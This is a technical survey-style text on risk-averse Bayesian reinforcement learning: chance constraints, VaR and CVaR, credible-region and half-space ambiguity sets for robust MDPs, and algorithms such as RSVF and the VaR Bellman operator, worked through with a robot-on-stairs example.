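The average probability of a fall does not show whether many accidents would happen together. Suppose one landing is known to cause a fall in 10 per cent of runs. On another, the chance of a fall is 2 per cent with posterior probability 0.9 and 82 per cent with posterior probability 0.1. The average is 10 per cent on both. If a hundred robots each make one run on the first landing, about ten fall. On the second, usually about two fall, but there is a one in ten chance that about 82 do. A chance constraint with p = 0.15 and δ = 0.05 accepts the first landing and rejects the second.

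Conversely, two landings can both satisfy the constraint even though their average chances of a fall differ. Suppose two other landings each have a 10 per cent chance of a fall with posterior probability 0.96. In the remaining 4 per cent of the posterior, the chance is 12 per cent on one landing and 100 per cent on the other. Both satisfy the constraint with p = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, but their average chances are 10.1 and 13.6 per cent.

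A chance constraint limits the average accident probability to p + δ(1 − p), because up to δ of the posterior may consist of models in which an accident is certain. With p = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.29, which is fairly close to p. With p = 0.0001 and the same δ, the average could be 0.05, five hundred times p. If accidents must be very rare, δ therefore has to be about the same size as p, or the average needs a separate limit. Conversely, an average of a ensures only that at most a/p of the posterior exceeds p.

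### What happens in the worst δ of models

VaR does not depend on how low the returns are in the models below the quantile. To illustrate why this matters, suppose there are 100 equally likely models and the robot can also ask a person to carry it to the dock, which gives a return of 40 in every model. The other returns are invented for the comparison.

| Policy | Return in 80 models | In 16 models | In 3 models | In 1 model |
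|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 80 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Keep to the wall | 65 | 55 | 50 | 20 |
| Be carried | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst δ share of models, here the worst five. A soft-robust mixture is a weighted average of the posterior mean and CVaR, with equal weights in the table below.

| Measure, with δ = 0.05 | Cut across | Keep to the wall | Be carried | Choice |
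|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 73.8 | 62.5 | 40 | Cut across |
| VaR | 60 | 55 | 40 | Cut across |
| CVaR | 15 | 45 | 40 | Keep to the wall |
| Soft-robust mixture | 44.4 | 53.8 | 40 | Keep to the wall |
| Worst case | 0 | 20 | 40 | Be carried |

Cutting across is the better choice under the percentile criterion, even though it is nearly worthless in four models out of a hundred. Its VaR would still be 60 if the returns in those four models were minus a million. The choice also depends heavily on δ. At δ = 0.03, the VaR of cutting across drops from 60 to 5, while the wall's VaR is still 50. Anyone who reports VaR for safety should therefore report it at several levels, or report CVaR beside it. The mixture has a similar problem, because its choice switches to cutting across when the weight on the mean exceeds 0.73.

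Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the worst case over the whole posterior a useless criterion. Every next state has positive density under a Dirichlet posterior, however many transitions the robot has seen, so the set of possible models includes one in which either route leads straight down the stairs. They describe an alternative by Bertuccelli and coauthors, who take the worst case over a finite set of models around the posterior mean, at distances that shrink as data accumulate. The guarantee depends on which models are in the set.

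CVaR also has a computational advantage. Katherine Chen and Michael Bowling, whose work Ghavamzadeh and colleagues review, study objectives that weight the percentiles of the return. They give a polynomial-time approximation when the weights never increase from worse percentiles to better ones and satisfy a smoothness condition. CVaR and the worst case meet these conditions, but VaR does not, because it puts all its weight on one percentile and none on worse ones. When the transitions are uncertain, however, the result holds only for a fixed horizon. The best policy may depend on the whole history, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps.

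CVaR can also treat randomness within a run separately from uncertainty about the model. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) give the example of a policymaker who wants to help the poorest 5 per cent of earners but doesn't know the income distribution. The policymaker could merge the possible distributions and look at the bottom 5 per cent of the mixture, or compute the average income of the bottom 5 per cent under each distribution and then average those figures over the worst half of the distributions. Han and colleagues prefer the second method and apply the same two layers at each step of an MDP. Their theory requires coherent risk measures, which include CVaR but not VaR.

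### A quantile at every step

The percentile criterion takes one quantile over whole models. Quantiles don't add up from step to step, so this objective has no Bellman equation in general. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, study an alternative that takes a new quantile at each step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · α-quantile over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }.

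Here p has the Dirichlet posterior for state s and action a. This is a Bayesian-risk MDP, a model that applies a risk measure to the posterior inside each Bellman update. It has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state, which a planner can find by repeated updates. However, α no longer has its direct meaning, because V(s) is generally not the α-quantile of the return.

For the robot on a single route, the two quantiles are equal because the corridor is the only state with uncertain transitions. They differ when several states are uncertain. For example, a route might cross 25 landings, where the amount each adds to the expected return has an independent Gaussian posterior with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. Without discounting, the total has mean 100 and standard deviation 2.5, so its 5 per cent quantile is 95.9. Adding up the 5 per cent quantiles for the individual landings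 gives 79.4, as if the planner had overestimated every landing at once.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose each landing independently has a 4 per cent posterior probability of being lethal. Because this is below 5 per cent, the 5 per cent quantile at every landing is a non-lethal value, and the route is calculated to be harmless. But the probability that at least one of the 25 landings is lethal is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 0.64.

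Song and colleagues prove that a stricter level at each step restores the guarantee. For a fixed policy in an MDP with S states, the level α becomes 1 − (1 − α)^(1/S). The one-step bound then holds in each state with posterior probability (1 − α)^(1/S). Because the states have independent posteriors, it holds in all states at once with probability 1 − α, and whenever it does, the calculated values are at or below the true ones. With 25 states and α = 0.05, the level at each step is about 0.2 per cent. The bound then accounts for the lethal landings, but in the Gaussian example it falls from 79.4 to about 64, far below the true quantile of 95.9. The VaR Bellman operator is based on the same one-step quantile and leads to smaller ambiguity sets.

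CVaR at each step takes account of the lethal landings even when they make up less than 5 per cent of the posterior. Lin and Zhou compute policies offline for Bayesian-risk MDPs with a class of convex risk measures. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) shows that the CVaR version becomes less pessimistic as data accumulate. For a fixed policy, the calculated value minus the true value is asymptotically normal, with a negative mean that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of observations. Song and colleagues prove the corresponding result for quantiles, so with either measure four times as much data halves the penalty. For the worst 5 per cent, the average one-step penalty is 1.645 posterior standard deviations with the quantile and 2.06 with CVaR, which is about a quarter larger.

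### Learning with a pessimistic objective

An agent that collects its own data has to try uncertain actions before it can become less pessimistic about them. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* proposed a strategy for choosing which actions are worth trying to reduce the uncertainty. Recent work measures learning by regret, the total return an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average loss per step goes to zero.

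Wang and Zhou bound the regret for contextual bandits, tasks in which actions don't affect later states. For CVaR over the worst 5 per cent, their agent draws 20 parameter values per action from the posterior and picks the action whose lowest draw is highest. Its regret relative to the best CVaR under the current posterior is at most of order √T ln T. The bound grows in proportion to 1/δ, so it is weaker when the agent guards against rarer models. They also prove that ordinary regret grows more slowly than T.

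Song and colleagues instead start their agent at a low quantile and raise it over time, especially for actions the agent has seldom tried. The agent's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against both the true optimal policy and the optimal value at the low quantile. Both bounds average over environments drawn from the prior. As Song and colleagues note, a bound for every fixed environment would be stronger, for the same reason that coverage for every model is stronger than average coverage.

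They tested the method in 100 runs of each task. In RiverSwim, an agent can collect a tiny reward by staying at the start or swim against a current to reach a distant reward. With ten states, agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. The agent with the rising quantile reached the far end. In a version of FrozenLake, a grid with slippery ice, a shortcut led into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9. The agents with fixed quantiles lost less than one that acted on a single random draw from the posterior, because they avoided the shortcut while they knew little about it. A quantile of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3.

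Raising the quantile helps the agent learn but weakens the safety guarantee. Once the quantile passes one half, uncertainty makes an action more attractive, so a robot that had learned to keep to the wall would be drawn back to the landing because it had tried the landing only ten times. Song and colleagues distinguish their aim from safe exploration, in which some actions are dangerous in the true environment however well the agent knows it. A robot that raises its quantile in this way would still need a separate limit on the probability of falling.

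## Using a credible region as the ambiguity set

The percentile criterion is NP-hard to optimise, but a robust MDP with a rectangular ambiguity set is easy to solve. If the set contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the robust return is a lower bound on the true return with at least that probability. Petrik and Russell use posterior samples to build a set that meets this condition. In the robot example, the radii computed this way replace the hand-picked values of 0.2 and 0.04.

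### Building the set and proving the bound

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. For each state-action pair, the planner does the following:

1. Draw m probability vectors from the posterior for that pair.
2. Average them to get the centre of the ball. (For a Dirichlet posterior, the exact mean αᵢ/α₀ is available without sampling.)
3. Compute the L1 distance of each draw from the centre and sort the distances.
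4. Use the distance at rank (1 − δ/(SA))m as the radius ψ.

The radius has no closed form, so the planner has to estimate it by sampling from the posterior. The method works for any posterior we can sample from, including those of hierarchical models in which states share information.

The proof starts with a union bound. Apart from sampling error, the true distribution for each state-action pair lies outside its ball with posterior probability at most δ/(SA). There are SA pairs, so the posterior probability that at least one true distribution lies outside its ball is at most δ.

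Now suppose that all of them lie inside, and take any policy π that assigns one fixed action to each state. Let v̂ be its robust values, v its true values, r its expected rewards and P its true transition matrix. (The rewards here depend only on the state and action.) The worst distribution in each ball gives v̂ an expected value no higher than the true distribution does, so v̂ ≤ r + γPv̂ in every state. Subtracting the Bellman equation v = r + γPv gives

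v̂ − v ≤ γP(v̂ − v).

Let d be the largest entry of v̂ − v. Each entry on the right-hand side is γ times a weighted average of the entries of v̂ − v, so it is at most γd. Hence d ≤ γd, and since γ < 1, d cannot be positive. The robust value is therefore at most the true value in every state.

The argument does not depend on which policy the planner chose, so the bound holds for all policies at once. This is stronger than Gupta's posterior feasibility, because the bounds for all policies can fail only within the same share δ of the models. The planner can therefore choose among policies using a hold-out dataset or outside knowledge. However, this guarantee requires a larger ambiguity set than a guarantee for a single policy does.

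### The robot's landing at 90 per cent

This example treats cutting across as the only uncertain state-action pair, with a Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior and δ = 0.1. The possible distributions over three outcomes form a triangle. Deviations from the posterior mean sum to zero, so the L1 distance from the mean is twice the largest absolute deviation, and an L1 ball around the mean is a hexagon. The ball that holds 90 per cent of the posterior has radius 0.50 and covers 37 per cent of the triangle.

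The usual frequentist radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from its probability. The L1 distance between the observed and true distributions is twice the largest gap in probability over all subsets of the next states. For one subset and n observations, the gap exceeds ψ/2 with probability at most exp(−ψ²n/2). There are fewer than 2^S relevant subsets, so a union bound over subsets and over state-action pairs gives

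ψ = √( (2/n) · ln(SA · 2^S / δ) ).

The robot has one uncertain state-action pair, three next states and ten observations, so the radius is √(0.2 × ln 80), or about 0.94. The guaranteed returns in the table assume that the robot always cuts across.

| Set | Centre (corridor, fallen, dock) | Radius | Share of triangle | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible region | (0.31, 0.23, 0.46) | 0.50 | 37% | 29 |
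| Hoeffding region | (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) | 0.94 | 81% | 4 |

The robot would need about 35 attempts, with the same proportions, before the Hoeffding radius fell to 0.50. But the smaller credible set relies on the prior, and it is still far from tight, because it guarantees a return of 29 at the 90 per cent level when the 5 per cent quantile of the return is about 38.

The term 2^S matters more in larger problems. Its logarithm is proportional to S, so the radius grows roughly as √S, and the number of observations needed per state-action pair to keep the radius fixed grows roughly in proportion to S. The number of pairs also grows with S, so the whole dataset has to grow about quadratically, as Petrik and Russell point out. They show that a planner who knows in advance how the states rank by value can replace 2^S with S, because only subsets that respect the ranking matter. For the robot, this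 reduces the radius from 0.94 to 0.82.

### Why the shape matters

A ball treats all errors of the same size alike, but many of them hardly affect the return. If two next states have the same value, it makes no difference how the probability is divided between them. Behzadian and colleagues measure the errors that do matter by the set's span. Write z(s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γv̂(s′) for the value of moving to s′, where v̂ is the optimal robust value function. The span β(s,a) is the largest difference in expected z between any two distributions in the ball for that pair. If y* is the best return under the percentile criterion and ρ̂ the robust return, then for δ below one half

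0 ≤ y* − ρ̂ ≤ max over s,a of β(s,a) / (1 − γ).

The left inequality holds because the robust policy achieves ρ̂ with posterior probability 1 − δ. For the right inequality, suppose the true model is in the set. Each robust update is then at most β below the true one, and these errors add up over time to at most β + γβ + γ²β + … = β/(1 − γ). The set contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, so with at least that probability no policy has a return above ρ̂ + β/(1 − γ). The best percentile policy also has a return of at least y* with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. When δ is below one half, these two events must overlap, so y* cannot be higher than the bound.

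The bound is a very loose estimate of the loss. The robot's credible ball for cutting across has a span of about 49, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is about 490, although no policy can earn more than 100. It also takes the maximum over all pairs, even those that no good policy would use. The bound is still useful for choosing between shapes of ambiguity set.

Behzadian and colleagues change the shape by giving each next state a weight wᵢ and requiring Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ ψ, where p̄ is the centre. A large weight allows less error in that state's probability. For any number λ, the span of this weighted L1 ball is at most 2ψ times the largest value of |zᵢ − λ|/wᵢ. If the squared weights must sum to one, the smallest bound comes from making all these ratios equal:

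wᵢ = |zᵢ − λ| / √( Σⱼ (zⱼ − λ)² ), with λ halfway between the highest and lowest z.

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik derived the same weights earlier, in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019). They also considered the L∞ ball, which limits the largest weighted deviation instead of the sum. Its weights are proportional to the cube root of |zᵢ − λ|, with λ at the median. They expect L∞ sets to do better when only a few states differ in value from the rest.

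The algorithm, in outline, has four steps:

1. Solve the ordinary MDP at the posterior mean and compute z for each pair.
2. Compute the weights from z.
3. Sort the weighted distances of the posterior samples and read off a new radius at the same rank as before.
4. Solve the robust MDP with the weighted balls.

Recomputing the radius in the third step is essential, because new weights change how much of the posterior a ball of a given radius contains. The containment guarantee holds with the new radius, so poor weights can make the bound loose but not invalid. The Bayesian planner can compute the weights and radius from the same data, because the guarantee is conditional on the data. The frequentist version requires weights that are independent of the data used for the radius.

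At the posterior mean, the robot's best policy keeps to the wall and gives the corridor a value of 67, so z is 60 for the corridor, 0 for falling and 100 for the dock. The respective weights are about 0.15, 0.70 and 0.70. If the corridor's value stays at 67, the worst-case value of cutting across once is about 46 with the weighted 90 per cent set, compared with 40 for the plain ball. But if the robot always cuts across, the corridor's worst-case value is much lower. The adversary can then reduce the return more by moving probability from the dock to the corridor, because the corridor's low weight allows larger errors in its probability. The guaranteed return is therefore only 33 with the weighted set, compared with 29 for the plain ball. Behzadian and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the nominal values may not give the best set.

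Another weakness of the midpoint rule for λ is that it gives equal weights whenever z takes only two values, because every |zᵢ − λ| is then the same. In one of Behzadian and colleagues' illustrations, z has the values 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the weights are proportional to 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which corresponds to λ = 0. The midpoint rule would have left the plain ball unchanged.

### Beta intervals for interval MDPs

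An interval MDP gives every transition probability its own lower and upper limit. Safety engineers often use this form because model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can compute worst-case probabilities for it. The Bayesian version needs no sampling because its limits are quantiles of each component's Beta distribution. *Inferring Markov Chains* notes that standard numerical methods can compute these quantiles.

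*An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability* (2018) compares this interval with the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Suppose a transition occurred k times in n attempts. With a uniform prior on its probability, both limits of the credible interval are quantiles of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). The exact interval uses Beta(k, n − k + 1) for the lower limit and Beta(k + 1, n − k) for the upper one, so it extends slightly further at both ends.

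The planner now has to divide δ among transitions instead of state-action pairs. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) divides it by S × A × S, the number of conceivable transitions, while *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it by the number that can occur. Both use frequentist intervals, but the arithmetic is the same for credible ones. With 100 states, four actions and three possible next states per action, the divisor is 40,000 under the first method and 1,200 under the second. Knowing which transitions are impossible is therefore useful even before the robot has collected any data.

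For the robot, splitting δ = 0.1 over three outcomes means the chance of falling is at most 0.51 and the chance of docking is at least 0.19. The guaranteed return from always cutting across is then 26.5, compared with 29 for the L1 ball.

These intervals do not capture how the components of a distribution vary together. The posterior probability that all the components lie within their limits has no closed form, but sampling can estimate it. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use such estimates to check whether intervals learned in one environment still fit another. For each state, they draw from a Dirichlet posterior for the new environment and count the draws that fall inside the old intervals. In practice they summarise the states by their median probability, which is not a guarantee for the whole model.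 If each of 100 independent states fits with probability 0.99, the median is 0.99 but the probability that all of them fit is 0.37.

### The cost of covering every pair

Covering every pair at once requires a very strict level for each. If cutting across is the only uncertain pair and δ = 0.05, its credible radius is 0.58. If the MDP has 100 pairs, the level for each is 0.0005, and the radius for cutting across grows to 0.92 even though it is based on the same ten observations. The worst distribution in that ball moves almost all the probability of docking to falling, so the guaranteed return is close to zero.

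Behzadian and colleagues call their construction impractical for large numbers of states and actions because of the union bound. With independent Dirichlet posteriors, however, the union bound is almost exact. It guarantees a probability of at least 0.95 that all 100 balls contain their true distributions, and the exact probability is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 0.951. The construction is conservative mainly because the adversary can push every pair to the edge of its ball at the same time, which is far less probable than any single pair being there. The union bound becomes loose when the posteriors depend on each other. If one unknown, such as the wetness of the floor, determined all the rows of the transition matrix, they would tend to leave their balls together, and a much lower credibility level for each ball would be enough.

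A joint region limits the combined error over all pairs, which can raise the guaranteed return. In the earlier example of 25 landings with independent Gaussian contributions, separate intervals centred on the means, with a total error probability of 5 per cent, guarantee a return of about 61. A single 25-dimensional ball holding 95 per cent of the posterior guarantees about 85, because one landing can be much worse than expected only if the others are close to their means. Even this guarantee is about 11 below the true 5 per cent quantile of 95.9.

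Behzadian and colleagues' safety theorem allows joint regions, since it requires only that the whole set contain 1 − δ of the posterior probability. But such a region is not rectangular, and solving the robust MDP is then NP-hard in general. In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) report that their own bounds, though tighter than those from credible regions, were still almost never violated. They attribute this to both the union bound and rectangularity.

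One compromise is to build the credible set over fewer unknowns. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) keeps, for each location, a set of threat types that remain plausible under the posterior. It translates these types into transition probabilities and takes the smallest rectangular set that contains those probabilities. This makes the problem tractable again, but the adversary may now combine transition probabilities that no single threat type would produce.

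### How many posterior samples the radius needs

The strict level also makes the radius hard to estimate. With δ = 0.05 and 100 pairs, the radius must be the distance that only 0.05 per cent of the posterior exceeds. Out of a thousand samples, an average of half a sample lies beyond that distance, so the rule picks the largest of the thousand distances. A new draw exceeds that maximum with probability about 1/1,001, twice the intended level. Over 100 independent pairs, the set then contains the true model with an average probability of about 0.90 instead of the intended 0.95.

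Petrik and Russell assume that sampling error is negligible, and draw 1,000 samples per state-action pair in their experiments. Their population model has 20 states and two actions, so at δ = 0.1 an average of 2.5 samples per pair lie in the tail, few enough for the radius to vary noticeably between runs. Behzadian and colleagues draw only 20 samples per pair. In their RiverSwim task, with six states and two actions, the radius is again the largest sampled distance, and a new draw exceeds it with probability of about 1/21. If the pairs are independent, all twelve balls contain their true distributions with an average probability of only about 0.56. The reported returns may still be valid lower bounds, because a lower bound can hold without containment, but the theorem does not guarantee this at the stated 95 per cent level.

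Generic accuracy bounds suggest that estimating the level of a credible interval precisely takes many posterior draws. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) shows that T draws determine this level to within ε = √(2 ln(4/η)/T) with probability 1 − η. For η = 0.05, a thousand draws give an accuracy of 0.09, and an accuracy of 0.0005 requires 35 million.

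The planner can do much better by aiming only for a radius that is large enough. Hong, Huang and Lam (2017) show in *Learning-based Robust Optimization* which of the sorted values is at or above a given quantile with a chosen confidence. If ε is the share of the posterior allowed outside the ball, even the largest of m distances is a large enough radius with confidence 1 − η only if (1 − ε)^m ≤ η. For ε = 0.0005 and η = 0.05, this requires about 6,000 draws. For the same confidence across all 100 pairs together, the planner needs about 15,200 draws per pair.

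More draws make the set smaller. With 6,000 draws, a ball whose radius is the largest sampled distance leaves out, on average, only a third of the allowed probability. With 100,000, the planner can leave 38 draws outside a given ball, compared with the 50 expected at the exact quantile. Hong and colleagues use separate samples for the shape and the size, because the result requires the shape to be fixed before the distances are computed. A Dirichlet planner can use the exact mean as the centre and compute the weights from it, so one batch of draws is enough. Even 1.5 million Dirichlet draws for 100 pairs take little time. Computing time is a more serious concern for hierarchical models, whose samplers produce correlated draws that carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

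## Why an ambiguity set can be smaller than a credible region

Suppose we only care whether the robot falls when it cuts across. The chance of falling has a Beta(3, 10) posterior, with 5 per cent of the probability below 0.07 and 5 per cent above 0.44. The interval between these values holds only 90 per cent of the posterior, but its worst case gives a valid bound at the 95 per cent level. If falling is bad, the worst case is the upper end, which the true chance exceeds with probability only 0.05. The same reasoning applies to the lower end if falling is good. No single payoff makes both ends matter, so a 95 per cent credible interval is wider than a 95 per cent guarantee requires. With more next states, the model can be wrong in more ways that don't affect the return, so the ambiguity set can be even smaller relative to the credible region.

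### The argument step by step

Petrik and Russell turn this observation into a general argument. The value of moving to s′ is w(s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γv̂(s′), where v̂ is the robust value function of the chosen policy. The true distribution over next states is p*, and p·w is the expected value of w under a distribution p.

1. The robust value is a lower bound on the true value if, for the policy's action in every state, the smallest p·w in the ambiguity set is at most p*·w. The proof for credible sets used containment only to obtain this inequality, and needed it only for the w computed from v̂.
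2. Given the data, the ambiguity set, the policy and v̂ are all fixed, and so is w. Only p* is random. The quantity p*·w is therefore a single random number. Let g be its ε-quantile under the posterior.
3. With posterior probability at least 1 − ε, p*·w is at least g. If the set contains any distribution with p·w ≤ g, the inequality in step 1 holds with at least that probability.
4. If the set contains no such distribution, its worst case is above g and the inequality holds with probability below 1 − ε.
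5. With ε = δ/(SA), a union bound over the state-action pairs makes all the inequalities hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

The distributions with p·w ≤ g form a half-space, the part of the simplex on one side of a flat cut. The ambiguity set has to intersect this half-space, but it doesn't have to contain the true distribution.

The saving comes from moving "for every w" outside the probability. A credible region satisfies the first of these conditions, and the second is weaker:

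- Pr [ min over p in P(s,a) of p·w ≤ p*·w, for every w | D ] ≥ 1 − ε
- for every w: Pr [ min over p in P(s,a) of p·w ≤ p*·w | D ] ≥ 1 − ε

Under the first condition, someone could look at the true model and then choose the w for which the set does worst. The interval from 0.07 to 0.44 satisfies the second condition at the 95 per cent level but the first only at 90 per cent. The argument above requires even less than the second condition, because the inequality has to hold only for the w that the planner ends up with.

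### Four sets for the same posterior

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an agent that takes one step and stops. The three possible outcomes have rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, their probabilities have a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior, and δ is 0.2. The expected return is 0.25 − 1.25p₃, where p₃ is the probability of the bad outcome. Since p₃ has a Beta(1, 20) distribution, it is below 1 − 0.2^(1/20), or 0.077, with probability 0.8. The exact 0.2-quantile of the return is 0.153, and its mean is 0.190.

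The table compares four ambiguity sets. The balls are L1 balls around the posterior mean, and the triangle is the set of all distributions over the three outcomes.

| Ambiguity set | Share of triangle | Posterior probability inside | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible ball, radius 0.31 | 10% | 0.80 | −0.003 |
| All distributions with p₃ ≤ 0.077 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.153 |
| Small ball, radius 0.059 | 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.153 |
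| The single distribution (0.46, 0.46, 0.08) | 0 | 0 | 0.153 |

The credible ball guarantees almost no return. Its bound fails only if p₃ is above 0.203, which has a posterior probability of 0.01, so a bound set for the 80 per cent level holds with probability 0.99. Most of the ball's radius covers errors in how probability is divided between the two good outcomes, and those errors don't affect the return. The small ball contains the true distribution with a probability of only 0.08, but its bound holds with probability 0.80.

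The set in the second row covers more of the triangle than the credible ball and holds the same share of the posterior, but it gives a much better bound because it extends less far towards low returns. "Smaller" here means extending less far in that direction.

Lobo and colleagues estimated these quantities from 100 posterior draws, obtaining a radius of 0.277, a guaranteed return of 0.025 for the credible ball and a quantile of 0.17. All three estimates are more optimistic than the exact values, but errors of this size are not unusual with so few draws.

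If w is known, the largest set whose worst case equals the quantile g is the set of all distributions with p·w ≥ g, as in the second row. Petrik and Russell warn that it usually isn't safe to intersect these sets over all possible w to get a single ambiguity set for all value functions. For some w, the other constraints may exclude every distribution with p·w = g, and the worst case in the intersection is then above the quantile. This cannot happen with two outcomes, where the intersection is an interval between two Beta quantiles, like the one from 0.07 to 0.44. Gupta proves that with a Dirichlet posterior over three or more outcomes, it does happen for some datasets.

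### Why the argument fails for confidence guarantees

The second step of the argument relies on w being fixed while the model is random. For a confidence guarantee, the model is fixed and the data are random, so w varies with the data.

Suppose a robot slides down a ramp and ends up on the left or the right, each with a true probability of one half. Its owner will put the charger on one side, so the value function is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). From a long log of slides, he calculates a 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the probability of each side, then puts the charger on the side the robot reached more often. Each bound alone is too high for 5 per cent of logs. The bound for the left is too high only when the log has unusually many slides to the left, and then he chooses the left. The same holds for the right. The bound for his chosen side is therefore too high for about 10 per cent of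 logs.

A Bayesian owner conditions on the log, which determines the side, and his bound for that side is correct with posterior probability 0.95. If ramps are distributed according to his prior, the bound is wrong for 5 per cent of them, but on perfectly balanced ramps the error rate is about 10 per cent.

Petrik and Russell accordingly say that their method does not work when frequentist guarantees are required. Gupta proves the stronger result that a closed convex set satisfies his frequentist guarantee for every linear constraint only if it is a confidence region, so a planner who wants that guarantee cannot use a smaller set.

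### The RSVF algorithm

In a full MDP, there is a circular dependency. The right half-space depends on v̂, which depends on the ambiguity set, which is supposed to meet the half-space. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), handles this by building up a list of candidate value functions:

1. Put an initial guess at the value function on the list.
2. For each state-action pair and each value function on the list, estimate the quantile g at level δ/(SA) from posterior draws. This defines one half-space per value function.
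3. For each pair, use a linear program to find the smallest L1 ball that meets all of that pair's half-spaces. The centre of the ball is free to move.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a policy and a new v̂.
5. If every ball meets the half-space for the new v̂, stop and report the policy and its robust return. Otherwise, add v̂ to the list and go back to step 2.

If the algorithm stops, the reported return is a lower bound on the policy's true return with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the stopping test is the condition in step 3 of the argument, and the other steps then apply. The guarantee holds even though v̂ comes from a search, because the search uses only the data and the posterior.

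Petrik and Russell point out that the theorem does not ensure a good bound. In the first round, the list contains one value function, so the smallest ball has radius zero and is a single distribution. That distribution can be any point in the half-space, and one far from the boundary would give a needlessly low value. They expect their bounds to be tight but leave the analysis of the approximation error to later work. A reviewer of their paper criticised this omission.

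RSVF may also never stop, since each new ball can lead to a v̂ whose half-space the ball misses. Petrik and Russell's implementation switches to credible sets after 100 rounds. They also suggest using credible sets only for the pairs that fail the test. Replacing those balls changes v̂, so pairs that had passed may now fail, but the planner can repeat the test and replace any new failures. A credible set meets the half-space for every value function, so a replaced pair never fails again and the process ends after at most SA replacements.

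### The VaR Bellman operator

Lobo and colleagues use the VaR Bellman operator, which needs neither the list nor the explicit sets. Each update computes w from the current values, takes the ε-quantile of p*·w for each action, and keeps the highest quantile. Song and colleagues use the same one-step quantile, except that Lobo and colleagues include the rewards in it because they may depend on the next state. Each update equals a robust update whose ambiguity set contains all distributions with p·w at or above the quantile for the current w. The set therefore changes with the value function, and the two converge together.

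Repeated updates converge to a single fixed point from any starting guess because the operator is a contraction. Adding a constant c to every value of v raises every quantile by γc, and raising some of the values never lowers a quantile. So if two value functions differ by at most c in every state, their updates differ by at most γc.

The lower bound for a policy with one fixed action per state uses v̂, the policy's fixed point under the quantile update. Because the data determine v̂, the quantile in each state is at most the true one-step value with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε = δ/S, then by a union bound this holds in all S states at once with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the proof used for credible sets gives v̂ ≤ v, where v is the policy's true value function.

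The level is δ/S instead of δ/(SA) because the policy uses only one action in each state. This doesn't depend on the quantile operator. A planner with credible balls could also divide δ by S if a guarantee for the chosen policy alone were enough, but shields need a bound over many policies. If a policy randomises between two actions in a state, the level has to be stricter because the quantile bound for either action may fail.

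The operator removes only part of the pessimism in a robust MDP. In the Gaussian example of 25 landings, it guarantees 64, which is only slightly more than the 61 from separate intervals and still far below the true quantile. Each landing has only one uncertain number, so the operator gains only the difference between a one-sided and a two-sided bound. Most of the loss comes from assuming that every landing is bad at once, which the operator still does. Lobo and colleagues say its main limitation is that it ignores correlations across states and actions.

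The gap between the best possible percentile return and the operator's bound provably shrinks at a rate of 1/√N as data accumulate. The operator requires more computation than credible balls because it computes a new quantile for every state-action pair in every update, whereas a planner with credible balls computes each radius once. With M posterior draws, one sweep through the states takes time proportional to S²AM.

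However, once a planner has chosen a policy, checking it on fresh posterior draws gives a tight bound on its return, whichever ambiguity set was used to choose the policy. For the single-action agent above, a planner who started with the credible ball would then also report about 0.153. A less pessimistic set is therefore useful in practice mainly because it may lead to a better policy.

### How much smaller the set can be

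Gupta calculates the possible saving for large datasets, when the posterior is close to Gaussian. Let μ be the posterior mean of the next-state probabilities and Σ their covariance matrix. The ε-quantile of p*·w then has the same form as for Gaussian rewards:

μ·w − z √(wᵀΣw),

where z is the 1 − ε quantile of the standard normal distribution. Now take an ellipsoid around μ that extends R posterior standard deviations in every direction. Its worst case is μ·w − R √(wᵀΣw), so R = z reproduces the quantile for every w at once. Gupta proves that this ellipsoid is essentially the smallest convex set with the posterior guarantee. With enough data, any other convex set with the guarantee contains a slightly shrunken copy of it.

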